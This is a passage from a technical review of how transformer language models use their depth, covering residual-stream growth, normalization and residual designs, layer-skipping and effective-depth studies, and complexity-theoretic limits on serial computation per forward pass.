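Heimersheim and Turner guess that the growth helps reduce the influence of old features. To erase a feature, a layer must add its exact negative, but the layer's normalized input doesn't show how large the feature is in the actual stream. It is easier to write new features slightly larger, so that old ones make up a smaller share. With growth of 4.5% per layer, a feature that no later layer changes falls to about a fifth of its original share of the stream after 36 layers. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should discourage this growth, but the learned scale factors in the normalization are often exempt from that penalty.

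Those scale factors do tend to grow. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that the scale factors before the MLPs change systematically with depth in 16 language models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of them follow nearly the same rising curve. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this as a learned signal of a layer's position, which would mean the growth serves a purpose.

### Why a long stream turns less

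With pre-normalization, a layer receives the same input whether the stream is $(3, 1)$ or $(30, 10)$, so it produces the same update. An update of $(-0.5, 1.5)$, which is perpendicular to both vectors, turns the short one by 27 degrees and the long one by only 3. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a single entry of the stream can become very large without much effect on what the next layer computes.

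A layer can learn to write larger updates on average, but it can't easily adjust their size for each token. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) grouped the stream vectors of ordinary models by direction and compared lengths within each group. Depending on the model, the 10th percentile was 19–28% below the group's average and the 90th percentile was 21–30% above it. The same update can therefore turn a shorter vector almost twice as far as a longer one in the same group.

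Length also affects how strongly a layer responds to changes made by earlier ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input. For one sublayer, with a normalization that rescales a vector of $d$ entries to length $\sqrt{d}$, it is

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + f_l'\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h_l\|}\left(I - \frac{h_l h_l^\top}{\|h_l\|^2}\right)$$

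Here $f_l'$ is the sublayer's derivative with respect to its normalized input. If the stream's norm is ten times larger, the second term is ten times smaller and the Jacobian is closer to the identity matrix $I$. Small changes from earlier layers then pass through almost unaltered, and the sublayer barely responds to them.

A layer that adds the same vector to every input has a Jacobian of exactly $I$, but it may still change every prediction. Larger output weights also increase $f_l'$, which offsets the effect of the longer stream. As with rotation, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream matters more than the stream's length alone.

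### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Song and colleagues argue that pre-normalization is the root cause of weak late layers. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and found that many layers after the 18th hardly affected MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, which normalizes after each addition, the late layers mattered most. To isolate the cause, they trained two Llama-style models of 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalization, and saw the same contrast. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the MMLU results, since Song and colleagues showed that MMLU can hide damage to late layers when researchers score it by probabilities.

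Their theory is less convincing. They prove that the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. In the exponential case, their bound on the gradient through the whole network stops growing with depth, and they conclude that very deep layers act almost like the identity. But the bound uses the same constants for every layer, which amounts to assuming that updates have a roughly fixed size, and such updates can't make the stream's norm grow faster than linearly. If the updates grow with the stream, as in GPT-2 XL, a deep layer's Jacobian doesn't have to approach the identity.

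Wenfang Sun and colleagues also measured Jacobians in Llama 2 7B and found that the matrices get closer to diagonal with depth. But they averaged the Jacobians over tokens, so entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others would partly cancel.

Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of both sublayers in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It lowered perplexity at every size they tested:

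| Parameters | Pre-normalization | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer fell from as much as 175 to about 25, and deleting late layers did more damage than before.

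It is not obvious why this should strengthen late layers. Suppose a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, so layer 64 writes an update of length 1/8 instead of 1. If updates are uncorrelated, the stream before layer 64 has length 2.4, and the layer's update is 5.2% as long as the stream, compared with 12.5% without scaling. The method limits growth by shrinking late updates more than it shrinks the stream, so late layers can gain influence only if training compensates with larger weights. The deletion test suggests that this happened in the small model.

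### Replacing the sum

Several designs from 2026 change how layers combine their outputs. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team, replaces the running total with a weighted average. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. The input to sublayer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{e^{\,w_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} e^{\,w_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j)}}$$

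Each sublayer has its own learned vector $w_l$, which determines how much weight the sublayer gives to each earlier output. The softmax makes these weights add up to 1, so $h_l$ can't be longer than the longest vector in the average.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so the practical version sums outputs as usual within blocks of sublayers and applies the weights only to the block totals. The Kimi Team tested it in a 27-layer model divided into nine blocks. The model has 48 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

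The size of the layers' outputs grew steadily with depth in the ordinary version, while in the new version it rose within each block and fell back at the next. The new version matched or beat the ordinary one on all 15 benchmarks. The score on MMLU rose from 73.5% to 74.6%, and on a mathematics test from 53.5% to 57.1%. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, from 36.9% to 44.4%, but that test has only 198 science questions, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers.

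The claimed 1.25-fold compute advantage comes from a separate series of smaller models, with up to 528 million active parameters. At the largest compute budget, the fitted curves give a loss of 1.692 for the block version and 1.714 for the ordinary design. Loss falls so slowly with compute that the ordinary design would need 25% more compute to close this 1.3% gap.

Hyper-connections take another approach and carry several residual streams. With one stream in each row of a matrix $X_l$, the update is

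$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, f_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that the product of many unrestricted $B_l$ matrices can explode or vanish. For example, a gain of 5% per layer compounds to a 19-fold gain over 60 layers.

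The manifold-constrained version, which DeepSeek introduced in *mHC* and later used in *DeepSeek-V4*, requires $B_l$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. *cmHC* (2026) notes that such a matrix never increases the norm of its input. For instance, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, values of 3 and 1 in two streams become 2.8 and 1.2, and their total stays at 4.

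The same property means the constraint doesn't stop ordinary growth. Mixing preserves the total across all streams, and each layer adds its output to that total, as in a standard residual stream. The constraint fixes an instability that hyper-connections introduced, so any benefit over a single stream must come from the extra streams and the flexible mixing.

### Controlling the angle or the size of an update

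Figliolia and Millidge, who work at the AI company Zyphra, designed a norm-agnostic network in which a layer controls how far the stream turns. It removes the part of the layer's output that points along the stream and rescales the rest to a vector $u_l$ of length 1. The update is then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \|h_l\|\,\alpha_l m_l\, u_l$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is a learned number for each layer, and $m_l$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the stream's direction. The stream turns by $\arctan(\alpha_l m_l)$ regardless of its length. If $\alpha_l m_l$ is 0.125, the angle is 7.1 degrees. Removing the aligned part is essential because, in an earlier version that only multiplied each output by the stream's length, the aligned parts compounded and the stream grew exponentially.

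They compared this design with standard models at five depths from 18 to 40 layers, each with about 900 million parameters. The new design had lower training loss at every depth, with the largest advantage in the deepest models. At 40 layers, it scored 53.4% on HellaSwag and the standard model scored 51.5%, though results on other tests were mixed. At 18 layers, the standard model's residual stream vector was about 120 times as long as the new design's. The total angle the stream turned through grew roughly in proportion to depth in the new design and more slowly in the standard one.

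A simpler method shrinks the updates by a factor that depends on depth. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 52-layer model with 501 billion parameters that uses a depth-scaled residual connection. Its $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule assumes that updates are independent, so that $n$ updates of length 1 add up to a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, which the factor brings back to about 1. If the updates are positively correlated, as they seem to be in GPT-2 XL, the sum will be longer. An earlier model, *Pangu Ultra* (2025), normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, and starts training with smaller output scales in deeper networks.

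Shrinking every update by the same factor makes early training gentler because it reduces the updates relative to the embedding. It doesn't make late updates larger compared with early ones, so it can make a deep network easier to train without giving the last layers more influence.

### Does growth cause weak late layers?

Growth in the residual stream and weak late layers occur together. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares otherwise identical models with 12 to 32 layers. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less useful on average. This is consistent with growth causing the weakness, but greater depth could also cause both separately.

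Most of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling is possible without limiting the stream's final size. Wenfang Sun and colleagues also tested an older method that only gives deep networks smaller starting weights. The variance at the last layer still climbed to about 175 during training, as in the ordinary model, but perplexity in the 130-million-parameter model fell from 26.73 to 26.04, which is 71% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling.

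An ablation in *Attention Residuals* suggests that access to distant layers matters more than limiting the stream's growth. In a 16-layer model, the full method lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. A restricted version, in which each sublayer could use only the embedding and the last eight outputs, reached 1.764. This version also takes a weighted average, so it should prevent unlimited accumulation just as well as the full method.

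Srivastava and Kanan made the stream grow even more. Their method, LayerRoPE, uses a few learned numbers to set how strongly each layer reads from the stream and writes to it, depending on the layer's depth. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it learned to shrink the layers' inputs and amplify their outputs, which raised the stream's variance 4- to 100-fold. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss of the five methods they compared at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In a separate test with narrow models, its loss fell almost steadily as depth increased to 512 layers, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

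A residual stream with a large norm is thus not harmful in itself. LayerRoPE amplifies the updates along with the stream, so this result is compatible with the idea that late layers become weak when their updates are too small relative to the stream. But the stream's growth may not be the reason late updates are relatively small. Training may lead to small late updates because they are enough to refine a nearly finished prediction, or because many similar layers average out their errors, as Liu and colleagues propose.

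### Did limiting growth make layers depend on each other?

Lower loss doesn't show that later layers build on earlier results. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested this for LayerNorm Scaling in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using far more training data than the original small experiments. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the depth score, which Csordás and colleagues introduced to estimate the depth of the layers that affect later tokens. Models with LayerNorm Scaling also reached their best performance at an earlier layer than ordinary models. At 1.7 billion parameters, their loss was no better, at 1.97 compared with 1.96 for the ordinary model.

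This conflicts with the deletion test on the 130-million-parameter model, where late layers became more important. The two studies differ in model size, training data and measure, but the larger study provides no evidence that limiting growth in this way makes a model use its depth better.

The evidence that the newer designs use longer chains of computation is indirect. In a search over model shapes at fixed compute, the best model with Attention Residuals was deeper and narrower than the best ordinary one. Longer chains could explain this, but so could better access to early outputs. The larger total rotation in norm-agnostic networks is ambiguous too, because layers could each rotate the stream without using one another's outputs. The rescaling also ensures that a layer's output rotates the stream unless the learned factors suppress it.

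The clearest increase in dependence on later layers comes from a method that keeps pre-normalization. Kapl and colleagues trained models that start shallow and grow during training by copying four layers from the middle. On a task that required tracking variables, an ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved up to the last layer. The grown models had almost the same loss as the ordinary model, but they scored 16.1% or 18.6% on mathematical word problems, depending on how the copied layers were chosen, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model.

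To test directly whether layers depend on earlier ones, they removed one layer at a time and measured the effect on every later layer. In the middle of the grown models, the third layer of each four-layer block relied on the output of almost all the layers before it. Reversing four consecutive layers did far more harm than swapping neighbouring groups of two or four layers, so the order within a block mattered. But the grown models tolerated swaps of whole blocks better than the ordinary model did, which suggests that successive blocks perform similar computations.

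## Do deeper language models compute new things or take smaller steps?

Deeper language models usually perform better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 pretrained models on a public leaderboard and found that the number of layers predicted their scores even after controlling for width. The extra layers could lengthen the chain of computation, letting a deep model combine results that a shallow one never reaches. They could also spread the same computation over more, smaller steps.

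### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K. Each layer's relative contribution stayed fairly level through the first half of the network. It dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value that it erases existing features, and a positive value that it strengthens them. After a short positive phase, most values in the first half of the network were negative. They turned positive near the middle, where the layers' contributions dropped. These interpretations are rough, because a layer that erases one feature and adds an unrelated one looks as though it only erases.

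To test whether layers depend on each other, the researchers skipped one layer and let the rest of the model run. They then compared each later layer's normal update $u_l$ with its update $\bar u_l$ after the skip:

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar u_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

If an update changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, this ratio is 0.22. The analysis used the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that even a rarely used dependence would count. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, yet it changed the output probabilities about as much. Late layers therefore affect the next-word prediction but work largely independently of one another.

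A second version of the test skipped a layer only for tokens up to a random position and measured the effect only on later tokens. This shows whether the layer computes something that later tokens reuse. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

Part of this decline follows from the architecture. An update can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the last layer's update can't reach them at all. This doesn't explain a sharp drop at the middle, where about 40 layers of attention remain. The test also used fixed texts. When a model writes its own text, late layers also affect later tokens by helping to choose the words that precede them.

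Other Llama models and two smaller Qwen 3 models showed a similar division, though it was weaker in those Qwen models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to work almost independently, and later layers, from about layer 40, used all of their results. Ten mathematics problems are also a small sample, and a maximum over them can depend on a single unusual token.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

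A model that solves a problem in steps within one forward pass must compute the second step in a later layer than the first. Problems with more steps should therefore use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the depth score, an average of layer numbers weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at later tokens. They calculated the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 questions at each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

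The score can miss differences in how layers work together. Four layers with importances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 have a depth score of 1.9, and so do four layers with importances of 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.3. In a second test, on individual problems, the researchers replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network. It did not need the numbers for later steps any deeper into the network than those for earlier steps, but it should have if it had worked through the steps in order.

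Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to model size and reasoning training. They used Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers and versions of them that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between update and stream turns from negative to positive
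- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives the results on GSM8K as a share of all layers:

| Model | Layers | Cosine sign (%) | KL divergence (%) | Top-five overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61 | 82 | 86 |
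| Its reasoning version | 28 | 61 | 7 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43 | 86 | 89 |
| Its reasoning version | 28 | 61 | 89 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65 | 85 | 96 |
| Its reasoning version | 48 | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| Its reasoning version | 64 | 67 | 88 | 92 |

Estimates of effective depth depend more on the measure than on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the three measures leave 17, 7 or 2 layers beyond the effective depth. The 7% for the smallest reasoning model is an outlier, since the same measure gives 75% and 89% for that model on two other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the lens, are somewhat unstable. The first measure describes the direction of updates and the other two describe when the model's output step can decode the answer, so none of them tests whether one layer uses another's result.

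Comparisons within one measure are more informative. Reasoning training did not consistently increase effective depth, and in the 32B model all three figures fell slightly. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they write longer chains of thought, not because they compute more deeply for each token. They also call the effective share of layers stable across model sizes. That description does not fit the cosine measure well, since its share ranges from 43% to 73%, and the four model sizes cover only three depths.

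Task difficulty had little effect either. The cosine measure put the boundary in Qwen2.5-32B at layer 43 on HellaSwag and layer 46 on AIME24, a hard high-school mathematics contest. The other two measures put it one layer earlier on AIME24 than on HellaSwag.

A more controlled experiment did find a difference. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short stories about family relations. For example, given that Ann has a son Ben and Ben has a sister Cara, the model must complete "Cara is Ann's". The stories took two to ten steps, with 100 stories for each length, and every answer was a single token.

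In most small models, the logit lens showed correct answers emerging at the same layer regardless of story length. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers emerged several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed this because they averaged over whole written answers. Many tokens in such an answer need little computation, so an average could hide the few that need more.

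This evidence contradicts the claim that models use the same depth for every problem. However, the effect is much weaker than it would be if each step added a layer or more, and the models did poorly on the longer stories.

### Matching a small model to a large one

Csordás and colleagues also trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5 14B, 1,344 maps in all, and measured how well each one predicted the larger model's vectors. If the larger model used its extra layers for new computations, its early layers should match the smaller model's layers, and its late layers should be hard to predict.

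Layers at the same relative depth matched best throughout the network. For example, the middle of the 28-layer model corresponded to the middle of the 48-layer model. The researchers concluded that the larger model is a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

The experiment covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. Both models start from token embeddings and end by predicting the next token, so their first and last layers should correspond whatever the layers between them do. The maps show which layers are most alike, but the part of the larger model's vectors that no map predicts could contain something new.

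### How far does each layer turn the stream?

Liu and colleagues considered a third regime besides the smooth path and the ensemble. In this regime, called compositional assembly, each layer adds a new level of abstraction, as in the representation view.

If language models work by compositional assembly, simple inputs should stop changing after a few layers, and a deeper model should repeat a shallow model's early layers before adding new ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream on two million tokens of web text.

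In Pythia-410m, the first and last of the 24 layers each turned the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by about 26 degrees. The remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so a model with twice as many layers took steps about half as large. This is strong evidence against the idea that every layer adds a new level of abstraction.

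The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is evidence against a smooth path, but it is not decisive. Even in networks trained to imitate a smooth process, neighbouring updates were far from parallel, though they were more alike than in networks trained to imitate an irregular one.

Nearly perpendicular updates are also awkward for a simple ensemble. If every layer attempts the same change $F$ and adds an independent error $\varepsilon$, the cosine similarity between two updates is about

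$$\frac{\|F\|^2}{\|F\|^2 + \|\varepsilon\|^2}$$

A similarity of 0.1 would mean that each layer's error is three times as long as the target change. Averaging over 22 middle layers would leave an error 64% as long as that change. Such an ensemble could work only if most of the error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. Alternatively, different groups of layers may approximate different target changes.

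### How fast should loss fall with depth?

The regimes also predict different relationships between depth and loss. If $N$ layers average out independent errors, the extra loss falls as $1/N$. If the layers follow a smooth path, each step has an error of only about $1/N^2$. The extra loss then falls as $1/N^3$ if these errors are independent, or as $1/N^2$ if they all point the same way and add up to about $1/N$.

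These steeper laws apply only after training has converged. If each layer's velocity is still wrong by a fixed amount, each step is off by about $1/N$. The independent errors then add up to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the loss falls as $1/N$, as in an ensemble.

The depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 for the Chinchilla models comes from fitting this formula to 203 results:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{m^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{D^{\gamma}}$$

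Here $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The other exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently, changed the depth exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2. On average, the formula's predictions were off by 0.4%. But the deeper Chinchilla models were also wider, so the fit had to separate depth and width terms that shrink together.

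With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the depth lowers the depth term to $2^{-1.2}$, or 44% of its previous value. The exponent's uncertainty of 0.3 gives a range of 35% to 54%. A converged smooth path would lower it to 12.5%. The other terms stay the same, so the effect on the total loss is much smaller. If the depth term accounts for 0.1 of a loss of 2.0, doubling the depth lowers the loss by 0.056, or about 3%, and doubling it again lowers it by another 0.025.

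A model's number of weights is roughly proportional to $m^2N$, and the formula also predicts the best shape when that number is fixed. If both exponents are 1, width and depth should grow in proportion, and at the best shape the width term is twice the depth term. Doubling such a model's depth requires narrowing it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The depth term then halves, but the width term rises by 41%, so their sum rises by 11%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that ordinary models of a fixed size gained nothing from becoming deeper and narrower.

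### Testing the regimes on small networks

The small networks that imitated a 128-block "teacher" had exponents close to 3 when the teacher was smooth, with identical blocks, and close to 1 when it was irregular, with independent blocks.

Liu and colleagues also gave each block of the student networks a second MLP, which should allow more accurate steps along a smooth path. The exponent rose to about 4 for the smooth teacher, below the predicted 5, and stayed near 1 for the irregular teacher, so more accurate steps help only when the path is smooth.

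The smooth teacher also produced an exponent near 1 when it put most of the probability on a few options, because students then learned very slowly. Next-word predictions are often this concentrated, so unfinished training remains a serious alternative explanation for the language models' exponent. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same law.

To illustrate how groups of layers could still build on one another, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the landmark's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one vector at a time from the run without noise. Restoring a vector at the landmark's name recovered the answer at several layers in one group, and restoring the vector at "downtown" did so at several layers in a later group. This is only one prompt, but the pattern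 is consistent with a short chain of groups in which extra layers mainly make each group larger.

### The same pattern in protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the layer-skipping test on 26 protein language models from seven families, which predict amino acids instead of words. Some predict the next amino acid, and others fill in hidden ones. In the models that fill in hidden amino acids, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other, hidden positions.

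In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and this difference from earlier layers was greater in larger models. The largest ESM2 model, with 15 billion parameters, had many such layers in its second half. Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations in 217 laboratory datasets. In the larger ESM2 models, the predictions were good by the middle layers, and the last layers improved them little.

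These models work with a vocabulary of about 20 amino acids. Late layers can therefore add little even in models that don't process natural language, predict the next token or rank many thousands of possible words.

Two families differed. In ESM3, which can take a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input, predictions of mutation effects hardly improved over the first 60% of the layers. These layers represented sequence and structure in similar ways, so they may mainly combine the two kinds of input. In ProGen3, which uses a mixture of experts, the contrast between early and late layers did not grow with model size.

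### Training and design change the result

Experiments from 2026 show that weak late layers are partly a result of how developers build and train models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* uses another measure, the usefulness score. It replaces one layer at a time with the best linear approximation and counts a layer as useful if this raises the loss by more than 10%. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers raised the number of useful layers from 12 to 17 but lowered their share from 75% to 53%. Average accuracy on two tests fell by half a point.

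Several changes then raised the useful share of the 32-layer model to 75%. These included longer training texts, stronger weight decay, keys and values shared between attention heads, and a mixture of experts. Average accuracy rose more than four points above the 16-layer model's. The paper attributes this to slower growth of the residual stream, but the changes could have helped for other reasons too.

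The way layers combine their outputs has a larger effect on how much they depend on each other. Wang and colleagues skipped layers in the last three quarters of 32-layer models. In the ordinary design, about 1% of skips changed a later layer's update by more than 45%, compared with 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full Attention Residuals. Swapping two of these layers raised the loss by more than 15% in 8% of cases in the ordinary design, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full Attention Residuals. A layer that averages earlier outputs will change when one of them disappears, so the skipping test partly reflects the design itself. But the loss of both newer designs also kept falling as models of a fixed size became deeper, up to 70 layers.

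The more efficient versions of these designs lost much of this benefit. The block version of Attention Residuals worked best with 20 layers. In the 32-layer model, the first eight layers gave almost no weight to their own running total and kept drawing on the embedding. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections worked best with 24 layers, probably because repeated mixing made their separate streams nearly identical.

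The training procedure can affect a model's depth score even when the design stays the same. Kapl and colleagues found that models grown in depth during training had higher depth scores than an ordinary model on both MATH and MQuAKE, with the clearest difference on MATH.

Training on a narrow task can also make a model use more layers for harder problems. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps used later layers. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems raised its measured depth, but only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

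Curth and colleagues found a clearer change when they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to longer stories emerged in later layers. These models solved new stories of up to ten steps but did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, and they lost their general language ability. When the researchers made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept that ability and solved the longer stories. The logit lens showed answers emerging at similar depths for all lengths in these models, although they spread the exchange of information between tokens over more layers for long stories.

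Models might also use depth more after longer training. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that separate passes through the same layers contributed almost nothing distinct in two models with little training. It proposes repeating the test at intervals during a longer training run. If distinct passes became more useful as training went on, too little training would partly explain the weak use of depth.

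## How many sequential steps could one forward pass contain?

Training determines how much of a model's depth is useful, but the architecture sets an upper limit. This limit is the serial depth of a forward pass, which is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Up and to the right, but not down

Take a transformer with two layers that reads three tokens. The table names the vector at each token and depth:

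| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| After layer 1 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Embedding | A1 | A2 | A3 |

Each vector depends on vectors in the row below, at its own token and at earlier ones. For example, C3 depends on B1, B2 and B3. Information can travel from A1 through B2 to C3, but it can't travel down, so C1, the most processed vector at the first token, has no effect on B2 or B3. Every route from the bottom row to the top has two layer steps. A text of a million tokens would widen the table but wouldn't lengthen any route.

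Information can return to the bottom only through a written token. The model uses C3 to choose a fourth token, whose embedding A4 starts a new column. The chain A1 → B2 → C3 → A4 → B4 → C4 has four layer steps. With $L$ layers, an answer that follows $T$ written tokens can depend on a chain of up to $(T+1)L$ layer steps. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, therefore adds serial computation. But a token from the 262,144-token vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 1B carries at most 18 bits of information, while the vector that produces it has 1,152 entries.

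### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The class $TC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length $n$, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and can take any number of inputs.

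Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within $TC^0$, assuming that every number in the network has a precision of order $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length. About 20 bits are enough to label each position in a text of a million tokens. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter for very long inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a fixed number of bits lowers the limit to $AC^0$, which has no majority gates.

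If $TC^0$ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, then no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Most theorists believe it is smaller, but as of August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open. The result is also asymptotic, so a particular model could still solve every system up to some size.

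### Shortcuts through sequential tasks

Some tasks need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. A person following a ball under one of three cups through eight swaps updates the ball's position eight times. A parallel method first groups the swaps into four pairs and combines each pair into a single rearrangement, all at the same time. A second round combines the four rearrangements into two, and a third combines those into one, which gives the effect of all eight swaps. For 1,024 swaps, ten rounds are enough. The method works because combining two rearrangements doesn't require knowing where the ball is.

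Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each input symbol. The number of layers needed grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

Some automata need even less depth. One layer can compute whether a light is on after many presses of a switch, because attention can count the presses and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. Two layers can track a position on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line. A fixed number of layers can handle any number of swaps of three or four cups. Rearrangements of five cups have a more complicated algebraic structure, and no fixed depth is enough for them at a practical width unless $TC^0$ equals $NC^1$, a class of circuits with logarithmic depth, which theorists doubt.

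The number of steps in a written solution is therefore a poor guide to the depth a problem requires. Bingbin Liu and colleagues found that models often learn shortcuts in ordinary training but then do badly on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

### What a little more depth adds

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal repeat a block of layers so that depth grows with $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. Such a transformer can simulate any finite automaton and decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. Under standard conjectures, a fixed-depth transformer can't do the latter for graphs of every size. The transformer first records which pairs of nodes share an edge. In each round, it then marks $i$ and $j$ as connected if some node $k$ is already connected to both. This doubles the length of the paths it can detect, so seven rounds are enough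 for 128 nodes.

The same constructions show what a fixed number of layers can do on inputs of limited size. For an automaton reading $n$ symbols, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it doesn't round the logarithm up.) For graphs, the same depths can handle 128 nodes and 2.1 billion nodes. But the graph method needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about $10^{28}$ for the larger graph, so the 2.1 billion figure has no practical meaning.

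These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained small transformers on a version of the five-cup problem, in which the model must combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the longest sequence that each model tracked with at least 95% accuracy. According to their fitted curves, doubling the depth from 12 to 24 layers raises this length from about 55 to about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model from 512 to 1,024 raises it only from 23 to 30.

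### What written steps add

The power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input. The table combines the results of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, with a later, tighter limit for short chains:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $TC^0$ |
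| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $TC^0$ |
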